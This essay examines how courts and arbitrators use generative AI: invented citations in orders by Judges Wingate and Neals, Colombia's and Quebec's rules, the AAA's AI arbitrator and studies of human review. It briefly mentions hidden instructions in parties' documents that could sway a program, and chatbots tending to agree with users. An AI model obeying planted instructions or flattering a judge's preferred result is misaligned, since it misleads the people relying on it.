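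Smith combined the two complaints in a much-quoted sentence, writing that the court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". The remark about an AI agent is a jibe, since Wingate had admitted to AI use only in the first restraining order and the panel had no direct evidence of who or what wrote the injunction's legal analysis. Smith inferred the policy agenda from the weakness of the injunction's reasoning. A reader can reject both remarks and still accept that the injunction had to be overturned.

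The invented facts mattered most in the decision to reassign the case to a different judge. The Fifth Circuit has two tests for reassignment, and the panel found that the case met both. Smith applied the three parts of the first test in a passage reproduced in Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026).

1. Would the judge find it hard to set aside earlier views or findings that turned out to be wrong? Smith thought so, because Wingate had cut the false facts out of his order without explaining why it should stand without them. He added that an embarrassed judge would be tempted to prove his first conclusion right.
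2. Would keeping the judge harm public respect for the courts? Smith thought it would, because the same judge would have to decide on facts and law quite different from those he had first relied on.
3. Would a new judge cause more waste than the change is worth? Smith answered that the earlier proceedings were already wasted and that the opinion would guide the new judge.

The second test is whether a reasonable observer might doubt the judge's impartiality. AI use alone is not a reason for removal under either test. If Wingate had withdrawn the first order, rechecked every line and explained why the remaining evidence still justified a suspension, the argument for removal under the first test would have been much weaker.

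The panel imposed no penalty on Wingate. The plaintiffs lost an injunction that had protected them for 14 months, although they might have lost it anyway because of the *Moody* problem. They now have to argue their case again before a judge who doesn't know it. They had not agreed to the use of Perplexity, and they learned of it at the same time as everyone else.

### Judge Neals and the intern

Two days after Wingate's first order, lawyers in New Jersey told another federal judge, Julien Xavier Neals, that one of his opinions contained similar errors. In that opinion, issued on 30 June, Neals had refused to dismiss a suit by investors who claimed that the drug company CorMedix had misled them about its efforts to win approval for a treatment. According to Grassley's (2025) letter to Neals, the company complained that the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they had never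 made, included quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited, and misstated the outcomes of cases.

Neals withdrew the opinion. He later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against chambers policy, and that the opinion had gone out before the normal review. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) presents both judges' explanations. In each, a junior staff member used a chatbot and a draft was issued without the usual checks.

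Neals had told his staff about his ban in person, and he now put it in writing. Wingate added checks instead of announcing a ban. A ban is simpler, but the intern had already broken one, and writing it down helps only if people had forgotten it or never heard it. Checks also catch errors unrelated to AI, but they take staff time, which reduces the time a drafting tool saves.

Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August, again refusing to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. The correction took him about a month, while Wingate's court took a day. The extra time doesn't guarantee that Neals reconsidered the whole ruling, but Wingate's court had very little time to do so.

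### What courts demand of lawyers

Courts have a settled rule for lawyers who file invented material. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law, regardless of who or what wrote the first draft.

In March 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in the briefs of two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. The count excluded typing errors and doubtful cases, so the real number was probably higher. The court ordered the lawyers to explain how they had checked the citations and whether they had used AI, and they replied that the order was void. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees* (2026) reports that the court fined each of them $15,000 and made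 them pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs. The judges wrote that a single fake case can be enough for a penalty, because a lawyer must personally have "read and verified" every citation.

The duty also applies to lawyers who only sign what others have written. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, decided by a federal judge in Mississippi in June 2026, both sides had filed briefs citing nonexistent cases. Lawyers from other states had written the briefs, and local lawyers had signed them, as the rules require. Ridgeway, one of the local lawyers, had discussed the substance of each filing with its author but had not looked up the cases. She did not use AI herself, and her firm had a policy on it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that she had been careless but had not acted in bad faith. She reported herself to the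 state bar, and the judge still sanctioned her. McClinton, the local lawyer on the other side, had allowed his signature to be used and did not know that the briefs were being filed.

Ridgeway's case shows how a second reader can become a formality. Her colleague could assume that a local lawyer would check the brief, and she could assume that the person who wrote it had read the cases, so each had a reason to be less careful. The same could happen in Wingate's chambers if the first clerk starts to rely on the second.

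A government lawyer in North Carolina gave an explanation very close to Wingate's. After an opponent found fabricated quotations in his filings, the lawyer blamed the "inadvertent filing of an unfinalized draft document". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Government Lawyer's Filings* (2026) reports that the judge set a hearing, asked the leaders of the lawyer's office to attend, and listed the possibly misleading explanation as a further ground for sanctions. Wingate gave his explanation in a letter, and nobody questioned him about it under oath.

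Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian* that the Fifth Circuit had ordered a lawyer to show why it should not sanction her for unsupported quotations and citations. After reading her responses, the court concluded that AI had drafted much of her brief, if not all of it.

An appeals court has no comparable procedure for a trial judge. It can reverse him, criticise him and, rarely, take a case away. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their rulings, and federal judges keep their posts for life unless Congress removes them. There are good reasons for these protections, because a judge who could be fined or sued by the losing side would be easier to intimidate. But they also mean that a judge who signs an invented citation faces lighter consequences than a lawyer who does the same, even though the judge's order has legal force and the lawyer's filing is only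 a request. Wingate wrote of his own orders, "It is my job to ensure the veracity of all cases cited." He also said he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct but did not say what it was.

ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?* reports that some observers blame AI first, though not only AI. That fairly describes where the false sentences came from, but the clerk, the intern and both judges had a duty to the parties, and Perplexity did not. Neither case is the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described, because the people involved could have found the errors by ordinary means.

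### Were the errors only clerical?

A clerical error is a slip in recording what a court decided, such as a wrong date or a misspelt name. Wingate used the term more broadly to mean a failure to confirm information, as opposed to an error "in core legal reasoning or the ultimate judgment". One way to test this distinction is to ask what each invented fact would have contributed to the decision.

Before temporarily suspending a law, a judge normally considers whether the plaintiffs are likely to win, whether they will suffer harm that money cannot repair, how the hardship to each side compares, and where the public interest lies. If three universities had already cancelled programmes, that would be good evidence of harm. Declarations are also evidence, regardless of what these four were meant to prove. The wording of the law affects whether the plaintiffs are likely to win, because a judge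 must know what a ban covers to decide whether it is too vague. The defendants' names matter because they identify whom the court has ordered to stop. The wrong list of plaintiffs is the closest to a clerical error, but the court must still know who is claiming to be harmed.

Wingate never wrote down which evidence justified his order once the false facts were removed. His best defence is that he reached the same result without them. The real plaintiffs had real complaints, some true evidence may have been enough, and an order can stand despite a minor error. But Smith, in a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), objected that Wingate had not explained why he included irrelevant material or why the order was justified without it. Irrelevant material should not have been in the order at all, and if the invented facts were relevant, removing them called for new reasoning.

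The repeated result is weak evidence for either side. A judge whose reasoning was sound all along would issue the same ruling again, but so would a judge reluctant to admit a mistake. Neals's second opinion is also weak evidence, although readers can examine the reasons in it.

The Sixth Circuit rejected a version of this defence from lawyers. It held that real authority for a legal point does not undo the harm of citing a false case for it. The same reasoning applies to *Cousins*. A genuine decision may support the point for which Wingate cited *Cousins*, but the state's lawyers still had to answer a case they could not read.

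### When the result is right

Suppose the first order had reached the right result and every fact in it had happened to be true, but nobody in chambers had worked through the argument. Something would still be wrong with the order, even though the parties would have no errors to report.

A judge who signs an order saying "the court finds" tells the losing side that someone weighed the evidence and found it convincing. If no one did, the statement is false even when the finding is correct. Botto's descriptions can suit a picture without explaining how it came about, which does little harm. But a losing party needs the explanation to decide whether to appeal, and she can only attack the reasons she has been given. If those reasons played no part in the decision, she may refute all of them without addressing what decided the case.

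The losing party is also owed a judge who considers its arguments. Smith objected that Wingate had accepted the plaintiffs' claims "with barely a glance" at the state's arguments. A hearing matters to the losing side largely because its arguments might change the judge's mind. If a program writes a fluent rejection of an argument the judge never considered, the party had no chance to persuade the person with the power to decide.

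Grassley told the Senate that it "confirms federal judges – not computer software", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. A judge may suspend a law passed by elected legislators because the Constitution gives her that power and holds her to certain procedures. A correct prediction of her decision lacks that authority, just as an accurate opinion poll cannot take the place of an election.

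Judges have never written everything they sign. Law clerks draft many opinions, and some judges ask the winning side's lawyers for a proposed order, then sign it with few changes. The objection to the order drafted with Perplexity therefore cannot simply be that the judge didn't write it. A clerk who has read the file can tell the judge why a draft relies on one witness and not another, and the judge can disagree. The clerk who used Perplexity could not have explained why the order cited four absent witnesses. Lawyers' proposed orders are harder to distinguish, because a judge may sign those without much thought too. But appeals courts have criticised that habit for decades, for the same reason, so the comparison is more an argument against careless signing in general than an excuse for using AI.

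The strength of the complaint depends on the order. If both sides agree to an extra week for filing a document, nobody needs the judge to reflect on it, and a generated order that records the agreement correctly wrongs no one. An order that stops a state from enforcing a law is near the other extreme. Most orders fall somewhere between these two, and a court that wants to save time with a drafting tool has to decide which of them a judge must still reason through. (Courts have begun to write rules on this.)

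## Limits that courts have set on judges' use of AI

Courts that have written rules on AI agree that a judge must decide the case but disagree about how much of the work counts as deciding. Colombia's Constitutional Court focused mainly on at what point a judge had consulted a chatbot. Quebec's courts listed tasks, and European Union law classifies AI software by its purpose.

### Four questions to ChatGPT

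The Colombian case concerned an autistic boy whose mother had no steady work and could not afford the charges for his therapies or travel to them. She sued his health insurer through a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. She won in December 2022, and on 30 January 2023 a second judge rejected the insurer's appeal. That judge, whom La Página identifies as Juan Manuel Padilla, put four questions to ChatGPT and included them in his judgment with its answers.

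Padilla's questions and the AI's answers appear in full in Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the Constitutional Court's review of his conduct. He asked whether an autistic child is exempt from charges for therapy, whether judges should grant a tutela in such cases, whether the charge is a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. All four answers favoured the boy. The first based his exemption on Law 1753 of 2015, whereas the Constitutional Court later based it on two other laws and a decree. The last confirmed that there were favourable rulings but named none for Padilla to look up.

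The Court considered whether a judge or a program had decided the appeal. It took a statement from Padilla, consulted universities, public bodies and ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, and in March 2024 used ChatGPT to compare the results. That August it concluded that Padilla had not handed over his role, essentially because he had reasoned through the case and decided it first. His judgment stated his conclusion, set out the constitutional rules and a precedent with matching facts, and applied them to the boy's case before he turned to ChatGPT.

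One way to apply this test is to delete the generated text and see whether the rest still gives a decision with reasons. Padilla's judgment passes, but that is weak evidence of how he reached his decision, because a judge could adopt a chatbot's answer first and then write up the case in the approved order. The main evidence of the actual order was the structure of the judgment and Padilla's own statement, and he was the source of both.

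The Court found that he had not fully met its requirements of transparency and responsibility, even though he had printed the whole exchange. He did protect the family's privacy by typing in no personal or medical details. The Court then set 12 principles for judges and court staff, including verification, human control and a ban on substituting AI for human reasoning. It also ordered the national judicial council to publish guidance within four months and to circulate the ruling, which the council did in Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

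On review, the Court also corrected an error unrelated to ChatGPT. The earlier rulings had ordered transport only to the boy's therapies, and the Court extended it to his other medical appointments. None of Padilla's four questions to ChatGPT concerned transport, and asking a chatbot to confirm a conclusion is a poor way to find omissions in it.

### What Quebec's judges may hand over

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judgment cited court decisions that did not exist. National Magazine's *Where’s the source for this?* says the judgment was for more than 120 million dollars in a commercial fraud case, and that the defendants have appealed. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI. The La Presse report still added to a sense of urgency among Quebec's judges, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). Marie-Anne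 Paquette, chief justice of the province's Superior Court, considers an invented citation more insidious than a weak argument because it looks legitimate, according to Vernier (2026), in *L'IA et les tribunaux*.

In September 2026 the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Québec and the municipal courts published joint guidelines. The full text, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, covers these tasks:

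| Task | Position |
|---|---|
| Correct, rephrase or translate a text the judge has written | Possible, except for draft judgments |
| Build a chronology | Possible, from facts the judge has already identified |
| Summarise testimony or a document | Possible, if purely descriptive |
| Find information in a document the judge supplies | Possible, with a check at the source |
| Transcribe or process a recording | Not recommended until the courts have evaluated a tool |
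| Look for outside information that could affect the result and that the parties have not debated | Not recommended |
| Assess evidence, reason about the law, choose the outcome or draft the reasons | Not recommended; elsewhere the text states that judges "must not" use AI for this |

Because of the exception in the first row, a judge may use AI to polish a speech but not a ruling.

For summaries, the guidelines distinguish descriptive selection from normative selection. Descriptive selection means reporting what somebody said or wrote, and in what order, so that a reader can check it against the source. Normative selection means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible, which only the judge may do. The distinction works well for a chronology of dated letters but less well for a witness who testified for three hours, because a one-page summary has to omit most of what she said. If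 it omits her remark that the street light was broken, whoever or whatever wrote the summary has in effect treated the light as irrelevant. The judge can restore the remark by checking the recording or their own notes. The guidelines require that check, but they also say it may cancel out the time saved.

Confidentiality narrows the permitted uses further. Judges should not give a program draft judgments, notes on a current case or anything that a law or court order protects. An optional checklist attached to the guidelines warns that these categories cover almost all material connected with a judge's deliberations. Documents from the parties also need to be inspected before a program processes them, because they may contain hidden instructions that would influence its answer.

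To counter anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, the same checklist prompts the judge to write her own analysis before consulting the tool and to keep a record of it. This record would be better evidence of who decided the case than the order of paragraphs in the finished judgment.

In the Cour supérieure du Québec's press release *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the four chief judges declare that AI cannot do the work of judging, "même en partie" (even in part). Their guidelines are recommendations and contain no penalties, but they make the judge responsible for every fact, quotation and citation, and a judge may not blame the tool for a mistake.

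From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 judges of the Superior Court of Québec tested nine specialised AI assistants in a pilot that excluded the final drafting of judgments. The court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that they used the tools most often to revise and rewrite text. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 16 (84%) thought AI compatible with judicial work under clear rules, and 12 (63%) recommended wider use. These judges had volunteered, and the organisers dropped a planned control group. The assistants were tested on sample questions, but the pilot does not show whether judgments got better or worse.

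The pilot report also notes that several judges had already been using ChatGPT and similar products on their own. The guidelines came out when the courts had no approved tool, and some judges may keep using the unapproved ones.

Canadian guidelines also say that judges may never delegate their power to decide. The Canadian Judicial Council issued the guidelines, which are cited by the Comité d'action, a federal committee on the courts. *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (Vernier, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the council sorted particular uses of AI into permitted, limited and prohibited.

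### A tax judge's account of his own method

In August 2025 the British tax judge Christopher McNall ordered HM Revenue and Customs to search its files again and hand over some of them. Taxpayers challenging their tax bills in eleven appeals, worth about £15 million, had asked to see more of the files. McNall wrote in his ruling, "I have used AI in the production of this decision." Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* reports that it was apparently the first published UK judicial decision of its kind.

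The judge in the First-tier Tribunal case *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) explained in his decision how he had used AI. He used it mainly to summarise the documents, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use it for legal research, and he weighed the arguments and framed the order himself. Official guidance directs judges to a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which keeps what they enter secure.

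McNall also explained that this case suited the method because the parties had agreed to a decision without a hearing, their arguments were all in writing, and he did not have to decide whether any witness was honest. The decision does not record any agreement by the parties to the use of AI.

The taxpayers and HMRC can check McNall's work better than outsiders can. The summaries describe their written arguments, so each side can see whether he misunderstood or missed one. Omission is the greater risk, since a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the best argument. Parts of the reasoning suggest independent thought. For example, McNall noticed that the taxpayers held eight documents missing from HMRC's list, and he devised a compromise on correspondence that neither side had proposed.

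McNall measured himself against the standard a higher tribunal set in *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC*, that a fair reading of the decision must make clear that the judge applied independent judgment. This standard has the opposite weakness to Colombia's. Because it is applied to the finished text, a fluent generated draft might pass even if the judge had barely thought about it. McNall's account of his method therefore provides information that the text alone could not.

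His use of summaries is close to what Quebec's guidelines allow, which is basing the descriptive part of a text on a fully checked summary. The main difference is that he had a secure tool.

### How much time a generated draft saves

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, noted how long he took to write 130 pages of factual findings and legal conclusions in the usual way. After issuing them, he had an AI tool draft findings for the same case from public court documents. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) quotes his conclusion that the parties could have had an answer in two months instead of ten.

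The ten months is the time actually taken, while the two months is an estimate that includes time for checking. Rodriguez already knew the case thoroughly when he read the AI's version, so he could spot errors faster than a judge who had never written the findings. The comparison also covers only one case, and AI might save less time where the evidence is less orderly. Duke Law School had not published the results when the article appeared in December 2025, and the article gives no count of invented or omitted facts. Without that count, nobody can tell how much checking the two months would have to cover. The answer matters to people waiting for money or custody of a child, who might get a ruling eight months sooner.

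Many American judges already use AI without waiting for better evidence. *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) describes a survey of federal judges that Rodriguez helped to write. Of the 112 who responded, more than 60% had used a common AI tool in their judicial work at least once, and about 22% used one daily or weekly. Rodriguez and two state judges told Wu that they decide a case before letting AI draft the ruling.

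Some judges also use AI before they reach a decision. In an age discrimination case, Rodriguez would upload all the evidence and ask for statements that appear discriminatory. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, described asking a tool whether the law supports a party's claims. Quebec's guidelines advise against both uses. These judges still decide the case, but they rely partly on material that a program has selected or assessed.

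Wu also cites a 2024 Stanford study in which legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17 to 33% of queries. At the lower rate, and if errors were independent, a judge who asked ten questions would get at least one faulty answer with probability

1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84.

Both companies replied that their tools have improved significantly since then and link to their sources. The links help a judge who opens them.

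### How the EU's AI Act treats courts

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The same rule covers similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court. It does not cover purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments. A tool that only improves finished human work or prepares for an assessment can also be exempt if it does not materially influence the decision. A grammar checker would probably be exempt, but a program that drafts reasons by applying a statute to the evidence probably would not.

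According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and the final decision must remain a human activity. A preamble guides how a law is interpreted but imposes no duties. The binding rules serve this aim less directly, by requiring suppliers to test and document high-risk systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Courts that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and tell people when it helps to make a decision about them. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for court systems, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

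Whether a system counts as high-risk under these rules depends largely on the purpose its supplier states. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT specifically as a tool for judges, so a European judge who copied Padilla's method might not be using a high-risk system. But a court that adopted a general chatbot for legal reasoning could take on a supplier's duties.

### Whether judges should disclose their use of AI

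The EU's duty to inform people goes further than most judges' practice. Quebec's guidelines do not require disclosure, and the optional checklist only suggests considering whether "hypothetical" disclosure of a judge's AI use would harm public trust. McNall noted that judges generally do not have to describe their preparatory work. In the United States, the federal courts' Administrative Office issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025 but declined to share it with Bloomberg Government. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, emphasise transparency and traceability.

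If courts scrutinise only the judges who disclose their use of AI, fewer judges will disclose it. Padilla voluntarily disclosed his use and became the subject of a constitutional review, while a judge who pasted in the same answers without comment might never have attracted attention.

A party deciding whether to appeal needs to know where errors are likely. Opponents of a duty to disclose AI use usually argue that judges do not reveal which paragraphs a clerk wrote, but generated summaries tend to fail in different places from a clerk's. They also argue that a notice about AI would give every losing party a ground of complaint, and some complaints would no doubt be opportunistic. McNall's account, which took eight short paragraphs, would still help a party considering an appeal, whereas a standard line at the foot of every judgment stating that AI may have assisted would not. Disclosure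 matters most when a program has summarised evidence or written reasons, and very little when it has corrected spelling.

### Does drafting the reasons count as deciding?

In a Quebec arbitration, operators of care homes claimed 1.225 million dollars in back payments from the public health service. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim in August 2025 because they had filed it too late. Judge Martin Sheehan annulled the award in April 2026. According to Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026), he found that every legal authority Jeanniot had used to justify the award was fictitious, and that these authorities were central to the reasoning. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had abdicated his role as decision-maker.

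The operators got the award annulled because they had agreed to a procedure in which a particular person, chosen for his expertise, would decide. An ordinary mistake of law would not have been enough. Sookman (2026) traces this reasoning to the maxim that "he who decides must hear", since a party gets a real hearing only from the person who will decide the case.

A comment posted in Jeanniot's name under the Droit-inc article disputes the finding. In it, he states that he wrote the whole award alone and completed its reasoning before adding references that others had offered him. He admits that he had no formal process for checking them. If this is true, the award would pass the deletion test that Padilla's judgment passed, because its reasoning would survive without the references. It would still have misled the parties about its legal basis. Sheehan did not have this explanation when he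 ruled, and the comment does not specify who or what supplied the references.

Both Padilla and Jeanniot claimed to have decided first. Even when that claim is true, leaving the reasons to a program is open to objection, because writing them is how a judge finds out whether the decision stands. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write". Suppose a judge leaves a hearing convinced that a landlord gave his tenant proper notice. When she goes to write down the date the notice arrived, she discovers that the landlord posted it after the deadline, so she has to change her conclusion. If she had told a program that the landlord wins and asked for reasons, it might have written that notice was "duly served" without giving a date. She could still catch the problem when she read the draft, but reading it would not force her to find the date.

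A rule that judges must decide a case before a program writes the reasons protects the parties against a program choosing the result, but it does little to protect them against the judge's own first impression. The program's reasons may make that impression look better supported than it is.

Clerks already draft many opinions, often after the judge has told them the result. Their drafting still tests that result, though the clerk does the testing instead of the judge. A clerk who drafts for the landlord has to look for the date, and a good clerk then goes back to the judge and explains that the landlord can't win.

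The comparison with a clerk therefore depends on whether a program would object too. Some would, particularly if the judge asked them to find gaps in the evidence. She could also ask for a draft in favour of each side, and if both were equally persuasive, she would know that a persuasive draft isn't evidence that she was right. Clerks are imperfect critics too, since they are often young and need the judge's recommendation for their next job. But chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a program is likely to agree with a judge who has already told it the result she wants.

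The judges who spoke to Wu instead compared generated drafts with the templates that courts use for routine orders. Somebody has already checked a template's fixed wording, so the court needs to check only what goes into the blanks. A generated draft is new each time, so somebody has to check all of it. The comparison works best for orders where the law allows only one answer, such as the interest due on an unpaid invoice at a fixed rate. Writing out the reasons for such an order is unlikely to change the result.

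In a contested case, the judge could keep most of the benefit of writing by noting each step of her argument, with the evidence for it, before a program turned the notes into prose. She would have found the missing date while making these notes. Colombia's Constitutional Court would probably accept this method if she disclosed it and checked the text. Quebec's guidelines advise against it, because she would be giving a program notes on a current case and letting it formulate her reasons.

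## The AI arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that runs private arbitrations, opened a service on 3 November 2025 in which a program drafts the award and a human arbitrator reviews, edits and signs it. Both sides have to opt in, whereas nobody had asked the care-home operators in Quebec about AI before they received an award built on invented authorities. The service takes only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, such as a contractor's claim for $40,000 of extra work that the client denies ordering. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), no major arbitration institution had previously deployed a tool that generates awards.

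### From claim to signed award

National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The claimant uploads its exhibits and legal authorities, and the system writes descriptions of them that the claimant can edit.
2. The respondent files its answer, and further replies may follow.
3. The system lists possible conflicts of interest for the parties to confirm. The Association then assigns a human arbitrator, whom the parties may accept or reject.
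4. The system summarises the case. The parties check the summary and comment on it.
5. The arbitrator reads the summary and the comments, then confirms the structure of the legal analysis.
6. The system writes the analysis and a proposed award.
7. The arbitrator reviews the reasoning and the result, revises them if necessary, and issues the award.

The fourth step is a good check on facts. If the summary leaves out the client's email approving the extra work, the contractor will notice, because she has money at stake and knows the file. But the parties get no similar chance to comment on the proposed award, so if the system applies the wrong clause of the contract to an accurate summary, only the arbitrator can catch the error.

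The Association itself considers the tool "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts, according to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026).

### Training, savings and use so far

The Association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. The Association says that the system does not search the internet while it works (Puri, 2026, *AI in ADR*). That should reduce invented authorities, though it can't rule them out.

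Past awards show how arbitrators decided but not whether they were right. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, published in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, the lawyer Omer Er warned that the awards carry arbitrators' biases and that the system may suppress novel arguments. If arbitrators have tended to reject claims for extra work that the client approved only by telephone, the system would probably learn to reject them too, even in the unusual case where the contract allows approval by telephone.

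All the figures on savings come from the Association. In its early tests, the AI arbitrator saved 20 to 25% of the time and 35 to 45% of the cost of ordinary documents-only arbitration. Akin's *International Arbitration* reports that the Association also projects that cases will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would save 40 to 50% of the time, about twice what the tests found. The two claims may measure different things, but a company deciding whether to opt in should not assume the larger saving.

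Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the system had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. A client who owes money and wants to delay payment has little reason to agree to a faster procedure. Because no cases had been decided, the savings quoted in the spring of 2026 were based on tests and projections.

In March 2026 the Association announced the Resolution Simulator, an extension that needs only one party (American Arbitration Association, 2026). It takes that party's documents and produces a non-binding simulated decision, for commercial as well as construction disputes. The Association also expected to open the AI arbitrator itself to other kinds of dispute later in 2026, but in November Mayer Brown still described it as limited to two-party construction cases.

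ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian competitor, gives its program a larger role. In its service for small disputes, launched in August, the program makes the findings and "reaches a decision", and a human arbitrator confirms that the reasoning is sound before the decision is released. In practice the two services may be more alike than their descriptions suggest, because the Association's arbitrator also starts with a finished result.

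### Why two companies can agree to this

A court's power comes from public law. It can compel a defendant to take part, and it owes him the procedure that the law prescribes, even if a cheaper one would have been good enough. An arbitrator has power over two companies only because they gave it to her. They may agree to do without witnesses or a public hearing, and they could even settle the dispute by tossing a coin. A judge may not decide a case that way. In 2007 Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge for misconduct that included tossing a coin in a dispute over a child's Christmas visit.

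The companies can also judge for themselves whether a saving is worth a risk. Suppose they are arguing over $40,000, ordinary arbitration would cost each of them $10,000, and the AI arbitrator would cost each $6,000. Suppose too that the AI arbitrator is two percentage points more likely to reach the wrong result. For the side that ought to win, the extra risk costs

0.02 × $40,000 = $800

on average, against a saving of $4,000. Both companies could sensibly agree. A court that made the same trade for them would be gambling with money that isn't its own, and the litigant who lost $40,000 because of it would have a grievance that the savings of other litigants do not answer.

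The calculation needs an error rate, but the Association publicizes savings instead. Er argued that consent has to be "both informed and explicit", which would require the institution to disclose how much the AI does and what data it was trained on. I'd also have it disclose how many drafts arbitrators had to correct, because a company could judge its risk better from that number than from a description of the training data.

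The parties also consented only to a draft that a human arbitrator has reviewed. If the arbitrator signs it without reading it, the parties have not received the procedure they chose.

### When agreement is weak

Companies can opt in after a dispute has arisen or in advance, in the contract itself. Opting in after a dispute is stronger evidence of a real choice, because each side knows what is at stake and has probably spoken to a lawyer. A company that agrees in advance may be accepting one clause among hundreds. Even in construction, the two sides may not be equally free to choose, because a small subcontractor often has to take the main contractor's terms or lose the job. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, expects the drafting of arbitration clauses to change as tools like the AI arbitrator spread.

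The problem is worse for consumers and employees. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the Association anticipates expanding into consumer and employment disputes. A phone company could then put the AI arbitrator in its standard terms, and a customer would have "opted in" by clicking a button two years before the dispute. American courts generally enforce arbitration clauses in such contracts, so the law might not protect her.

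The customer, who has only one dispute, would also face an opponent with more experience of the system. A company with 500 similar disputes can learn how the program tends to decide, and a tool like the Resolution Simulator would let it test different versions of its argument first. The Association could avoid much of this by accepting a consumer's agreement only after the dispute has arisen, and by offering a human arbitrator at the same price. If the human costs more, she may choose the program because she can't afford the human.

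### How well people review a machine's work

Human review justifies the service only if the arbitrator notices errors in a draft. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler version of this task in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In two experiments, people judged a series of defendants with advice they believed came from an AI system. Some saw the advice before giving their own judgment, and others saw it afterwards. Wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it first.

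Professional judges are prone to anchoring too. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, gave 167 federal magistrate judges a case about a severe injury and asked how much compensation they would award. Some of the judges also read a plainly meritless request to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for certain federal suits. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000. A draft award gives the arbitrator a figure much more directly, along with reasons for it.

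Some judges do not defer to algorithms. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly selected the cases in which a judge deciding on bail received an algorithm's risk assessment. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, and an earlier analysis found that they had little effect on those decisions. But a judge can easily ignore a risk score, whereas an arbitrator who disagrees with a full draft has to find the faulty step and write something better.

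That extra work may discourage corrections. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to supply a correction for each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who favoured automation. The task was far from legal work, but an arbitrator has a stronger version of the same incentive, because reversing a draft's result may take a day, while approving it takes only a signature.

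A better tool makes fewer errors for the reviewer to catch. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with the reasoning model o1-preview, with a legal tool that retrieves sources, or without AI. The students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis, but their work included some invented material. Work done with the retrieval tool contained about as much invented material as work done without AI. This result gives some support to the Association's decision to limit its system to a closed set of materials. It is less informative about misapplied law, which a reviewer can't find by checking whether a source exists.

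One remedy is to have the reviewer decide first, as Quebec's checklist already suggests to judges. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar measures on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The measures reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than explanations from the AI did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Agudo's results, from a task closer to law, also support having the reviewer decide first.

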